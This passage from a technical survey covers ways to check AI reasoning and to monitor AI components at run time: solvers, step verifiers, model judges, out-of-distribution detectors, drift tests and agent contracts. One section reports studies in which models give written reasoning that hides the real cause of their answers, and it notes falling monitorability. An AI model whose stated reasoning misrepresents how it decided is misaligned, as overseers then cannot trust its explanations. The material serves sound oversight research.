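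Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets with three measures, giving 168 comparisons. LogicTrack improved the result in 133 of them. The table shows two typical successes and two of the exceptions.

| Model and dataset | Correct answers, before and after | Unverified steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 54%, 80% | 37%, 24% |
| Gemini 2.5, FOLIO (logic) | 79%, 78% | 76%, 28% |
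| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA (exam questions) | 62%, 55% | 46%, 16% |
| Gemini 2.5, SARA | 78%, 77% | 55%, 68% |

A fall in unverified steps is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the search selects steps that pass the same kind of check. Correct answers are a more independent measure, and in the LogiQA case they became less common while the steps appeared to improve. On the tax questions, Hu and colleagues also tested the two halves of the score, fidelity and verification, separately. Each raised correct answers about as much as the complete score did. GPT-4o-mini gained 10.7 points with fidelity alone and 12.9 with verification alone, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.0 and 9.6. Verification alone reduced the share of unverified steps, but fidelity alone increased it in both models.

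Both systems depend on a correct translation. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) points out that a solver given the wrong formulas can return a valid result for the wrong problem. The surrounding software should also read the result directly from the solver, not from the model's summary.

### A countermodel for the full disk

The explanation "a full disk stops the service; the service stopped; so the disk is full" shows both what a solver can do and where its usefulness ends. The solver receives the two premises and the opposite of the conclusion:

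- full → stopped
- stopped
- ¬full

It returns "sat" with the values full = false and stopped = true. These values are a countermodel, a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. With only two propositions, a person can find it by listing every case:

| Disk full | Service stopped | "A full disk stops the service" | "The service stopped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true |
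| yes | no | false | false |
| no | yes | true | true |
| no | no | true | false |

Both premises are true in the first and third rows, but in the third the disk is not full. The solver establishes only that the premises allow another cause. It has no information about network cards, so an engineer has to work out what that cause might be. By contrast, the solver would accept the step "a full disk stops the service; the service is running; so the disk is not full".

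*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends such counterexamples back to the model to indicate which step failed and why. It also translates each step in two ways and compares the results, to avoid mistaking a translation error for an error in the model's reasoning.

The step passes once someone adds the premise "the service stops only if the disk is full". That premise is false, because a failed network card also stops the service. A program that looks for missing premises could easily suggest it, because adding it makes the argument valid. The error would then be caught only if a person or a judging model noticed that the premise is false.

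### Checking a diagnosis

The step is not a valid deduction, but it may be a reasonable diagnosis. If most stopped services in the past had full disks, a full disk is a good first guess. If the system rejected every step that does not follow with certainty, it could not diagnose anything.

Diagnosis is a form of abduction, which is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. Horváth (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Procedural Abduction Done by Smart Cyber-Physical Systems*, cites a formal definition of an explanation. Given general knowledge *T*, observations *M* and possible hypotheses *H*, an explanation is a set *S* of hypotheses from *H* such that *S* is consistent with *T* and the two together entail *M*.

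A solver can check both conditions. It now tests whether a full disk would lead to a stopped service, which reverses the direction of the failed deduction. A full disk, a failed network card or an expired certificate would each stop the service, so all three are explanations. The solver can exclude a hypothesis that would not account for the failure, such as a printer without paper, but it cannot choose among these three. Horváth notes that several published criteria for choosing between explanations conflict with one another.

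The choice requires new evidence. As Horváth describes, a hypothesis can predict further data, and finding them tends to confirm it. A program can use this as follows:

1. List the rival explanations, with an entry for causes nobody has thought of.
2. Use the solver to remove those that contradict the facts or would not produce the observed failure.
3. Work out what each remaining explanation predicts about something the system has not yet measured.
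4. Choose a harmless test for which the predictions differ.
5. Carry out the test before any destructive repair, and revise the probabilities.

Suppose past incidents suggest a 60 percent chance of a full disk, 30 percent of a failed network card and 10 percent of an expired certificate. For simplicity, this leaves out unknown causes. The system tries to write a small file to the disk over a separate maintenance connection. This fails 95 percent of the time if the disk is full, and 5 percent of the time otherwise, for example because of wrong permissions. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each cause:

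P(cause | result) = P(result | cause) · P(cause) / P(result)

The overall chance of a failed write is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.59. The probability of a full disk after a failed write is therefore 0.57 / 0.59, or 96.6 percent.

| Cause | Before the test | If the write fails | If the write succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk | 60% | 96.6% | 7.3% |
| Failed network card | 30% | 2.5% | 69.5% |
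| Expired certificate | 10% | 0.8% | 23.2% |

A second request to the stopped service would not help, because it would fail under all three explanations. Reading the disk sensor again would not help either, because if the sensor is stuck, it would repeat the same false reading. The write test is useful because it does not rely on the sensor.

If the true cause is missing from the list, the calculation assigns its probability to the wrong explanations, and one of them may look almost certain. A result that no listed explanation predicts is therefore a reason to stop and ask a person. Even a correct calculation leaves a risk, here about 3 percent, that the repair deletes logs unnecessarily. Horváth calls ampliative reasoning "a risk-taking strategy" and sees reducing that risk as a design goal.

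Generalisation is also ampliative. If a component concludes from ten incidents that server 12 always stops when its disk passes 95 percent, it is making a prediction about every later occasion. A monitor can record each time the disk passes that level, including the times when the server keeps running. One such time refutes "always", although "usually" may still be true. If the system recorded only incidents, the rule would always appear to hold, because the record would contain no counterexamples.

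### Learned step verifiers

Many steps cannot be translated well into logic or tested quickly. For these steps, another option is to train a model, called a process reward model, to recognise bad ones. The best-known early example is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and a model learned to predict the labels. When this model chose the best of many attempted solutions, 78 percent of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 72 percent for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

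Researchers now usually measure such verifiers on ProcessBench, a collection of worked mathematics problems published in 2024. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the task, which is to find the first wrong step or state that there is none. If *a* is the accuracy on solutions with an error and *b* the accuracy on correct ones, the score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

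A verifier that accepts everything is right about every correct solution, but its score is 0 because *a* is 0.

In the original ProcessBench study, a verifier trained on the data from Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5. Later work has improved on this, mainly by using more labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained with a new method scored 9.2 percent higher than an ordinary one trained in the same setting. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result because it was trained on many more labelled steps. A verifier trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low.

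A verifier's score can itself be unreliable. The model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore outputs two numbers for each step, an estimated probability *μ* that the step is correct and a measure *κ* of how reliable that estimate is. It then lowers the score of uncertain steps:

*s* = *μ* − 0.5 · √( *μ*(1 − *μ*) / (*κ* + 1) )

With *μ* = 0.8, a reliable estimate (*κ* = 15) gives a score of 0.75 and an unreliable one (*κ* = 1) gives 0.66. If the minimum score is 0.7, only the step with the unreliable estimate needs further checking.

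Some errors become visible only later in the reasoning. *GPRM* (2026) checks whether each step is correct in itself, whether it still serves the goal and whether later steps use it reasonably. The drawback at run time is that the program must let the model continue to the end before it can judge a step.

Learned verifiers suit systems that must score many steps quickly in a subject with plenty of labelled examples, which mostly means mathematics. The ProcessBench figures offer little evidence about how well the same models would judge steps in a server diagnosis.

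### A second model as judge

A general language model can judge reasoning in any subject without special training, and it can explain its objections. The evidence on how it compares with a trained verifier is mixed. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that general models used as judges usually perform worse. In the original ProcessBench study, however, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, both higher than the verifier trained on Lightman and colleagues' data. Even o1-mini got roughly one judgement in eight wrong, on problems with clear right answers.

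Cui and colleagues compared SymDiag with a panel of judges on 240 arguments that people had checked. Both methods used GPT-OSS-120B. SymDiag achieved the highest F1 score of all the methods tested, 70.7, and its lead was especially large on logic and general questions. The result is still modest, and it comes from the system's developers. The score is not comparable with those on ProcessBench because the task was to classify whole arguments, not to find the first wrong step.

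*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) stresses that recognising a wrong final answer and finding a faulty step are different abilities, so a judge that is good at one may not be good at the other. It also warns that using the same family of judges to train and then evaluate a model makes the test circular. The problem is wider when components check one another, because a judge can share the errors of the component it checks.

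### Self-critique

The check that takes the fewest resources is to ask the model to review its own work. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared this with checks by a separate program on logic puzzles, such as working out who owns which pet and lives in which house. The program keeps a grid of the values still possible for each person. If a claim from the model contradicts the grid, the program rejects it. Otherwise, the program crosses out the values the claim excludes. In one version, the program also identifies the unsolved cell with the fewest possible values left. All the results below are for Claude Haiku.

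| Method | Logic puzzles solved (of 14) | Scheduling puzzles solved (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2 | 0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Answer followed by self-critique | 5 | 2 |
| A program checks each step | 12 | 5 |
| A program checks each step and gives hints | 14 | 4 |

Self-critique helped, but much less than the program. The number of puzzles was small, and the pattern is odd, since with self-critique the model solved four of the five hard logic puzzles and none of the four easy ones. The program's hints also contributed to its success, along with its error checking. In a further test, the model solved every puzzle with hints alone and 72 percent with checks alone. Its main difficulty was often deciding what to work on next.

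The program tests only consistency, so it can accept an invented claim that doesn't contradict anything. The method also works only on problems that break down into single claims whose consistency a program can check. These include arithmetic problems, for which Usmanova and colleagues adapted the program. In a test on eight word problems, the model solved all of them with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the program's checks could not improve the score. In a test on six financial problems, it solved all six with the checks and five with step-by-step reasoning alone.

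Self-critique is still worth using to catch slips such as a miscopied server number, because it needs no second model and no translation. But the model may miss its own misreadings, so a favourable review alone should not permit a destructive repair.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

All these methods examine what the model wrote, but they do not establish that the written reasoning led to the answer. The term "faithful" can be confusing here, because Cui and colleagues apply it to any argument with a correct final answer and no detectable defect in the reasoning, regardless of how the model reached the answer.

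Faithfulness matters less if someone can check the whole argument. If every premise is true and every step follows, the conclusion is true even if the model guessed it first and wrote the argument afterwards. Faithfulness matters more in a diagnosis, where an engineer may skip testing the network card because the model wrote that it had considered the card and ruled it out. It also matters to anyone who uses the reasoning to predict what the model will do in the next incident.

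To test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached an answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) summarises two results of such tests. In one, prompts biased toward a wrong answer lowered accuracy by a third, and the models justified their answers without mentioning the bias. In the other, models trained to reason at length named the true cause of their answer in as few as 25 percent of cases for some types of hint. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that monitorability has decreased, meaning that the model's written reasoning is a less dependable guide to what it is doing.

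The builders of the incident-response system can run a similar test on stored incidents. For the diagnosis on server 12, they would change one input and replay the incident several times, because a single run might differ by chance.

| Change to the input | "Full disk" diagnoses in ten runs |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Disk reading lowered from 100 to 40 percent | 8 |
| Old ticket removed | 2 |

With these invented numbers, the ticket mattered far more than the reading, although the explanation mentions only the reading. The engineers should also remove both inputs together. If either one alone is enough to cause the diagnosis, removing them one at a time changes nothing, and both wrongly appear irrelevant. These replays take too long for most decisions during an incident, but they can show in advance which kinds of explanation an operator should not rely on.

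## Checking that the system still suits its situation

The calculation that gave a 96.6 percent probability of a full disk assumed that the write test rarely fails on a healthy disk. If someone changed the permissions on the maintenance connection so that the test failed on every server, the component would still calculate 96.6 percent, even though a failed write would no longer be evidence of a full disk.

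Proofs and tests done before release also rest on assumptions about the system's surroundings. An assumption monitor checks whether those assumptions still hold while the system runs.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, use one description of the environment for both the proof and the monitor. Their method is for agents that decide by explicit rules about their beliefs. One example is a car's cruise control with four beliefs: conditions are safe, the driver is accelerating, the driver is braking, and the car is at the speed limit. Each time the agent reads its sensors, the model checker must try all 16 combinations, so the number of states grows quickly. Engineers can reduce that number by assuming that some combinations never occur. The researchers'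 language for such assumptions, EAASL, has three kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| when | One belief can hold only while another does | The driver accelerates only when it is safe |
| before | One belief must appear before another | The driver accelerates before the car reaches the speed limit |
| cause | An action must lead to a belief | After the command to open the mast, the rover believes that the mast is open |

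The method has five steps:

1. An engineer lists the agent's beliefs, its actions and the constraints.
2. A compiler turns the list into a trace expression, a formula that describes the permitted sequences of events.
3. Another program turns the trace expression into a model of the environment, which supplies the agent's perceptions during model checking.
4. The model checker searches for a run that violates the required property.
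5. If there is none, the same trace expression becomes a monitor for the running system.

In a trace expression, *ϑ* : *τ* means "an event of type *ϑ*, then whatever *τ* permits", and ∨ separates alternatives. Let safe⁺ and safe⁻ stand for gaining and losing the belief that conditions are safe, and acc⁺ and acc⁻ for the belief that the driver is accelerating. The first constraint in the table then becomes, in slightly shortened form:

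W₁ = (safe⁺ : W₂) ∨ (safe⁻ : W₁) ∨ (acc⁻ : W₁)

W₂ = (acc⁺ : W₃) ∨ (safe⁻ : W₁) ∨ (safe⁺ : W₂) ∨ (acc⁻ : W₂)

W₃ = (acc⁻ : W₂) ∨ (safe⁺ : W₃) ∨ (acc⁺ : W₃)

The agent holds neither belief in W₁, only "safe" in W₂, and both in W₃. W₁ has no branch for acc⁺, so the monitor reports a violation if the driver accelerates in unsafe conditions. W₃ has no branch for safe⁻, so the monitor also reports a violation if conditions become unsafe while the driver is accelerating.

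Ferrando and colleagues tried the method on the cruise control and on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity patrolling four points.

| | Model checking without constraints | Model checking with constraints | Monitoring time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s | about 0.5 ms |
| Rover | ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s | about 0.68 ms |

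The monitoring time did not increase with the length of the run, and memory use hardly changed.

To show why the monitor is necessary, the researchers changed the cruise control so that it could no longer override the driver. They wanted to prove that once the car has believed conditions to be safe, it will always eventually believe so again or be braking. This is false for the changed program, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from braking. However, the model checker proved the property under the assumption that drivers never do this. The researchers then accelerated in unsafe conditions in the simulator and could make the car crash. The monitor reported the violated assumption as soon as they accelerated.

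On the rover, the mast was deliberately made to fail to open. The monitor reported the failure only when the rover issued its next command, which was to turn its wheels, because the constraint has no deadline.

The researchers staged both violations in simulators, so the experiments do not show how often real surroundings break such assumptions. The monitor checks the agent's beliefs, not the road, so a faulty sensor can hide a violation. Ferrando and colleagues had not yet proved that the generated environment model matches the trace expression, and they list this proof as future work.

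### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can write down all the conditions under which a neural network works, because its designers trained it on examples instead of specifying them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor for such components and tried one of each on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

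- An operating-domain monitor checks stated conditions. Theirs compared the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach path.
- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. Theirs measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in each image, and rejected extreme values.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network itself is failing. Theirs compared the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections.

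They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the network's training data. The first two columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| operating domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| out of distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
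| out of model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| all three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected so many good results that the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than before. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2 percent, and the out-of-distribution monitor alone did little better. The monitors were deliberately simple, and the comparison is a little unfair to the operating-domain monitor, since an aircraft outside the approach path is outside the conditions the designers intended, even if the network finds the runway.

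Large changes are easier to detect. When Dario and colleagues added strong noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 percent of images and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected all of them. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught fewer than 6 percent of these errors, perhaps because it depends on the network that the noise had disturbed. In medium fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 79 percent of images, though the network was right about three quarters of those. The researchers conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

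Better engineering may not remove all of these errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many popular detectors measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. Some measure the network's uncertainty, which can be high for a familiar but ambiguous input and low for an unfamiliar one. Others measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, which also differs from unfamiliarity. Larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

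### Setting the threshold

Most detectors output a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Conformal inference is a way to choose this threshold with a known limit on false alarms. Suppose the engineers of the incident-response system have 99 ordinary incidents that they did not use to build the detector. They calculate a score for each, with higher scores for more unusual incidents. For *n* calibration scores and a false-alarm limit *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score:

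*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95

The detector raises an alarm for any new score above the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If the new incident is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places trigger an alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is 5 percent. With fewer than 19 calibration scores, a detector with a 5 percent limit on false alarms could never raise an alarm.

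Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value. With high scores as the unusual ones, it is:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

A new score with four calibration scores above it has *p* = 5/100 and just triggers the alarm.

The calculation depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. This assumption fails if the calibration incidents all come from quiet weekends, or if someone removed the untidy ones. The detector in *iDECODe* (2022) applies random transformations to each input, so the paper needed an argument that the scores remain exchangeable.

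Even when exchangeability holds, the 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that a team with an "unlucky" set can have too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. With 99 independent scores, about one team in ten would get a false-alarm rate above 8 percent. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the limit with a stated probability. To be at least 90 percent sure of a rate no higher than 5 percent, the team would have to use the 98th smallest score as its threshold. The detector would then miss more unfamiliar incidents.

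Calibrating the false-alarm rate does not ensure that the detector is any better than chance at finding unfamiliar incidents. A program that scores incidents at random can also be calibrated to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and it will detect only 5 percent of unfamiliar incidents. A useful detector must give unfamiliar incidents higher scores than ordinary ones, and calibration on ordinary incidents cannot show whether it does.

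A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a component processes 10,000 inputs a day, ten of which are unfamiliar. If the detector finds eight of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar inputs, operators receive about 500 false alarms a day along with the eight real ones.

Published scores are a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a familiar one. Because a deployed detector works at one threshold, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, also reports the share of normal inputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of anomalies. For one of its nine types of anomaly, the detector with the better AUROC had more false alarms. Results also depend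 on the test procedure. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found only a small advantage for detectors that take the system's actions into account. A less strict pilot test, which compared scores within the same run, would have shown an advantage ten times as large.

### Slow drift

Surroundings can also change so gradually that no single input looks unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calls for monitors that detect shifts in the data as a whole, as well as individual unfamiliar inputs. The obvious method, testing every day whether unusual scores have become more common, will eventually give a false alarm if each test has a 5 percent chance of one.

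A sequential test allows for this repetition. Suppose at most 5 percent of scores are above the threshold in normal conditions, and the engineers want to know if the share rises to 15 percent. They keep a running number *W*, which starts at 1:

1. If a score is above the threshold, multiply *W* by 0.15/0.05 = 3.
2. Otherwise, multiply *W* by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.895.
3. Report drift when *W* reaches 20.

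Each factor is the probability of the observation if 15 percent of scores are unusual, divided by its probability if 5 percent are. If the chance of an unusual score never exceeds 5 percent, the probability that *W* ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the system runs. If the chance is 15 percent from the start, *W* typically takes about 43 inputs to reach 20.

One of the test's two weaknesses is that it takes much longer to detect drift after a long quiet period, because *W* becomes very small (about 0.006 after 100 inputs with five unusual scores). In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy that amounts to raising *W* back to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This makes false alarms inevitable in the long run, but with a limit of 1,000 instead of 20 they are on average at least 1,000 inputs apart. A rise in the share of unusual scores to 15 percent then takes about 100 inputs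 to detect.

The other weakness is that the test assumes a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If an unlucky calibration set has made the rate 10 percent, *W* will eventually reach its limit without any drift. Clusters of unusual scores, such as those from 20 incidents caused by one broken switch, have a similar effect. Engineers should also keep the original calibration scores, because if they recalibrate on the latest data every month, each small shift becomes part of what counts as normal.

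### Comparing predictions with outcomes

All these monitors check inputs, so they miss a change in what the inputs mean if the inputs still look the same. For example, after a software update the usual error message about disk space might appear whenever the database runs out of memory. Only the results of the repairs would show that the diagnosis is now wrong.

To check outcomes, the component has to record a prediction before it acts, such as "deleting old logs will restart the database within ten minutes, and it will run for a week". The software later records whether the prediction came true. The test for drift also works here, with wrong predictions instead of unusual scores. However, a correct prediction does not prove that the diagnosis was correct. If the repair script also restarts the server, the restart may have fixed a problem that had nothing to do with the logs.

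Some outcomes take a long time to arrive, which delays the alarm. Suppose the system handles 20 incidents a day, and the share of wrong diagnoses jumps from 5 to 15 percent. The test needs about 100 outcomes, or five days of incidents, and each outcome is known only after a week. The alarm comes after about twelve days, by which time the system has made about 240 diagnoses, about 36 of them wrong.

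Counting outcomes as they arrive also distorts the result. A failed repair may be obvious within minutes, but a success takes the full week to confirm, so the first results after any change are mostly failures. If operators instead mark an incident as solved at once and reopen it when the fault returns, the first results look too good. The software should count an incident only after its waiting period ends.

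Missing outcomes are a bigger problem. Suppose 100 predictions are due and the system has results for 60, three of them wrong. The error rate appears to be 5 percent, but depending on the other 40, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 3 to 43 percent. Those 40 may well differ from the 60, for example because operators took over the difficult incidents and did not record what they found. Collecting more results in the same way would not show whether they differ. If the engineers follow up ten of the 40 at random and find three wrong, their best estimate for all 100 is 15 percent.

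### When the reasoning mechanism no longer fits the task

A component can fail even with familiar inputs and true facts if its method does not suit the problem. Many diagnostic programs assume only one fault to keep the search small. With 50 possible faults, there are 50 single-fault explanations but 1,225 two-fault explanations.

Suppose a server refuses to write files and does not respond over the network. A full disk explains the refused writes and a failed network card explains the lack of response, but neither explains both. A broken circuit board would. If the chance of each fault on a given day is as follows, and the faults are independent, the program picks the wrong explanation:

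| Explanation | Chance per day | Considered by a single-fault program |
|---|---|---|
| Full disk and failed network card | 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000 | no |
| Broken circuit board | 1 in 1,000,000 | yes |

Two faults are ten times as likely as the broken board, yet the diagnosis of a broken board is consistent with the facts and accounts for every symptom. The sign of trouble comes later. If a technician replaces the board, including its network port, the server responds again but still refuses to write files. Other methods also have characteristic signs that their assumptions have failed:

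| Method | Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-fault diagnosis | There is one fault | A repair removes only some of the symptoms |
| Comparison with past incidents | Similar incidents have similar causes | The most similar past incidents had different causes |
| Combining several readings | Sensors fail independently | Sensors with the same power supply go wrong together |
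| Planning ahead | The situation stays the same during planning | Facts expire before the plan starts |

A monitor can look for each of these signs. When one appears, the component can switch to a broader method, such as a search that includes pairs of faults.

Engineers at Delft University of Technology have developed indicators for a related question, whether a mechanism built for one task suits another. In *An underpinning theory and approach to applicability testing of constructive computational mechanisms*, Li, Horváth and Rusák (2022) used four indicators to assess whether software designed to guide people out of a burning building would also suit managing traffic, assisting home carers and coaching footballers. The last column applies these indicators to a diagnostic component.

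| Indicator | Question | Possible run-time check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the task need these functions, in this order? | Is this a fault, or a planned shutdown? |
| Suitability | Do the algorithms and data structures fit the task? | Does the diagnosis explain every symptom? |
| Efficiency | Is the computation fast enough? | Does the answer arrive before the readings expire? |
| Sufficiency | Does the whole achieve its targets as circumstances vary? | Do repairs still work after the servers change? |

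To check efficiency, Li and colleagues subtract sensing and messaging delays from the permitted response time. Traffic management has to respond within 1 second, and these delays can take up to 0.6 seconds, leaving as little as 0.4 seconds for computing. All 34 functions of the evacuation software were relevant to traffic, but seven of its 45 algorithms would be too slow because a traffic system may have to track 1,000 vehicles at a time. For home care, 11 of the functions were not relevant, but none of the reusable algorithms was too slow.

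The first three indicators are percentages of usable parts. Their geometric mean gives an overall score, which has the advantage of falling to zero if any of the three is zero. But each indicator counts every part equally, so a faulty assumption in one algorithm out of 45 would lower suitability by about two percentage points, even if it made every diagnosis wrong. The scores are therefore more useful for estimating how much work an adaptation needs than for deciding whether a mechanism is safe to use.

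Li and colleagues made their assessment before reuse, mostly by judgement and by projecting measurements from the fire case. Some of their figures could also serve as assumptions to monitor. For example, they describe the evacuation task as involving 40 to 300 people or objects at a time, so a monitor could raise an alarm when there are 600.

### Sorting an alarm

An alarm from any of these monitors shows that something does not match, but not what. Ferrando and colleagues note that a violated assumption need not mean danger, since pressing both pedals at once may not cause a crash, and they leave open how to tell serious violations from acceptable ones. Engineers can narrow down the cause with the following procedure, while a fallback keeps the system safe:

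1. Measure the same thing in a way that does not share the sensor, the connection or the software that processed the event. If the results differ, suspect a sensor fault or an error in the monitor's input.
2. If the measurement is right, run the monitor on stored traces from before the alarm. If the assumption used to hold in comparable situations and no longer does, the environment has changed.
3. If the older traces contain the same violation, the assumption was wrong from the start. Repeat the verification without it. If the property still holds, the assumption was unnecessary. Otherwise the model checker produces an example of how the violation can cause harm.
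4. Ask the people responsible whether the outcome was actually bad. If the system broke its requirement and did what they wanted, or met it and did not, the requirement is wrong.

Step 4 is necessary even if an earlier step has found a cause, because an alarm can have more than one cause. It is also the only step that can find a problem when no monitor has raised an alarm.

Suppose the incident-response system must bring disk usage below 95 percent, and its designers assumed that deleting old logs would always do this. After a repair, the monitor reports that usage is still 100 percent.

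| Cause | What the engineers find | What they correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The server itself reports 40 percent | The sensor, and every conclusion based on it |
| Changed environment | Last week someone moved the logs to another disk | The list of disks, then the verification |
| Wrong assumption | Space becomes free only when programs close the deleted files, and old traces show the same delay | The assumption, then the verification |
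| Wrong requirement | The database has reserved space and runs normally on a full disk | The requirement, which should concern the database |

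## Checking components that interact

A component's checks depend partly on assumptions about other components. When those assumptions fail, every component can pass its own checks while the system as a whole does harm.

Suppose the diagnostic agent in the incident-response system guesses that the disk of server 12 is failing and saves the guess as a note. The reporting agent reads the note and states in the incident report that the disk is failing, citing the note. Later the diagnostic agent looks for confirmation, finds the report and marks its diagnosis as confirmed. A checker that compares each statement with its source accepts both statements because both sources exist and contain the claim, even though nobody has tested the disk.

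Timing can also cause a failure. For example, an operator approves a repair and then revokes the approval, but the repair tool starts work before the revocation arrives. The approval service records the revocation correctly, and the repair tool acts on the latest message it has received, which is an approval, but the system still carries out a repair that the operator has forbidden.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

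To find circular citations, a program can trace each claim's sources backwards, looking for evidence from outside the group of agents, such as a sensor reading or a log entry. A claim is unsupported if every path ends at an agent's own statement or returns to a claim already on the path. In the example, the report cites the note, which cites either nothing or the report. A truth maintenance system needs the same test to prevent two facts from justifying each other.

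The test works only if messages identify the original evidence, not just the sender. *SoK* describes a comparable rule for professional fact-checkers, whose code of principles requires them to describe their sources in enough detail for a reader to repeat the check. Knowledge imported from another site must also identify its original evidence, because that site may have received it from the local system.

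### Contracts between components

A contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. In the definition that Xiao and colleagues use, a contract has a set of variables, a set *A* of behaviours that satisfy the assumptions and a set *G* of behaviours that satisfy the guarantees. A component *M* meets the contract if

⟦*M*⟧ ⊆ *G* ∪ *Ā*

where ⟦*M*⟧ is the set of everything *M* can do and *Ā* contains the behaviours that break the assumptions. A broken guarantee therefore counts against the component only if the assumptions held. In one of their examples, an agent that issues refunds assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantees to stay within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit and the agent keeps to it, the engineers should repair the service.

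Their monitor makes this distinction while the agent runs. It marks a contract as "idle" if the assumptions have permanently failed, as "fail" if the guarantee has permanently failed but the assumptions have not, and as "active" otherwise. It blocks an action in either of the first two cases, so a failed assumption does not leave the agent free to do anything. One available condition is whether an agent reads data that another agent wrote. An engineer could use it to prohibit the diagnostic agent from treating the incident report as evidence.

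Xiao and colleagues check each contract separately and search the collection for conflicts. They leave combining the contracts of several agents to future work, but the general method is well established for other systems.

### Combining two guarantees

Suppose the engineers want to limit how late a repair can start after an operator revokes its approval. They write one contract for the approval service and one for the repair tool, then derive a contract for the whole system from the two.

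| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Approval service | nothing | It sends each revocation within 1 second of the operator's decision |
| Repair tool | Each revocation arrives within 3 seconds of the decision | It starts no repair after the revocation has arrived |
| Whole system | The network delivers each message within 2 seconds | No repair starts more than 3 seconds after the decision |

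The argument has three steps:

1. The approval service sends the revocation within 1 second, and the network delivers it within another 2. It therefore arrives within 3 seconds, as the repair tool assumes.
2. Since its assumption holds, the repair tool must keep its guarantee and start no repair after the arrival.
3. No repair can therefore start more than 3 seconds after the decision.

One component's guarantee has replaced an assumption of the other, and only the assumption about the network remains. The result also shows that a repair may still start up to 3 seconds after the operator has revoked approval, and someone has to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

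Now suppose the team that runs the approval service changes it to send messages in batches every 10 seconds, and updates its contract to match. A revocation can now take 12 seconds to arrive. The approval service meets its new guarantee, and the repair tool still starts no repair after a revocation has arrived, so both pass their own checks. But the system can start a repair 11 seconds after the operator has forbidden it. A program that repeats step 1 whenever a contract changes would find the error before any repair takes place. An assumption monitor at the repair tool could also find it by comparing the time of the operator's decision with the time the revocation arrived, if the two machines' clocks agree closely enough.

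### Circular assumptions

In this example, the approval service's guarantee does not depend on the repair tool. The argument can fail if each guarantee depends on the other. Let *d* mean that the diagnostic agent's claims are true, and *r* that the reporting agent's claims are true. Suppose each agent guarantees true claims as long as the claims it receives are true:

*r* → *d*  and  *d* → *r*

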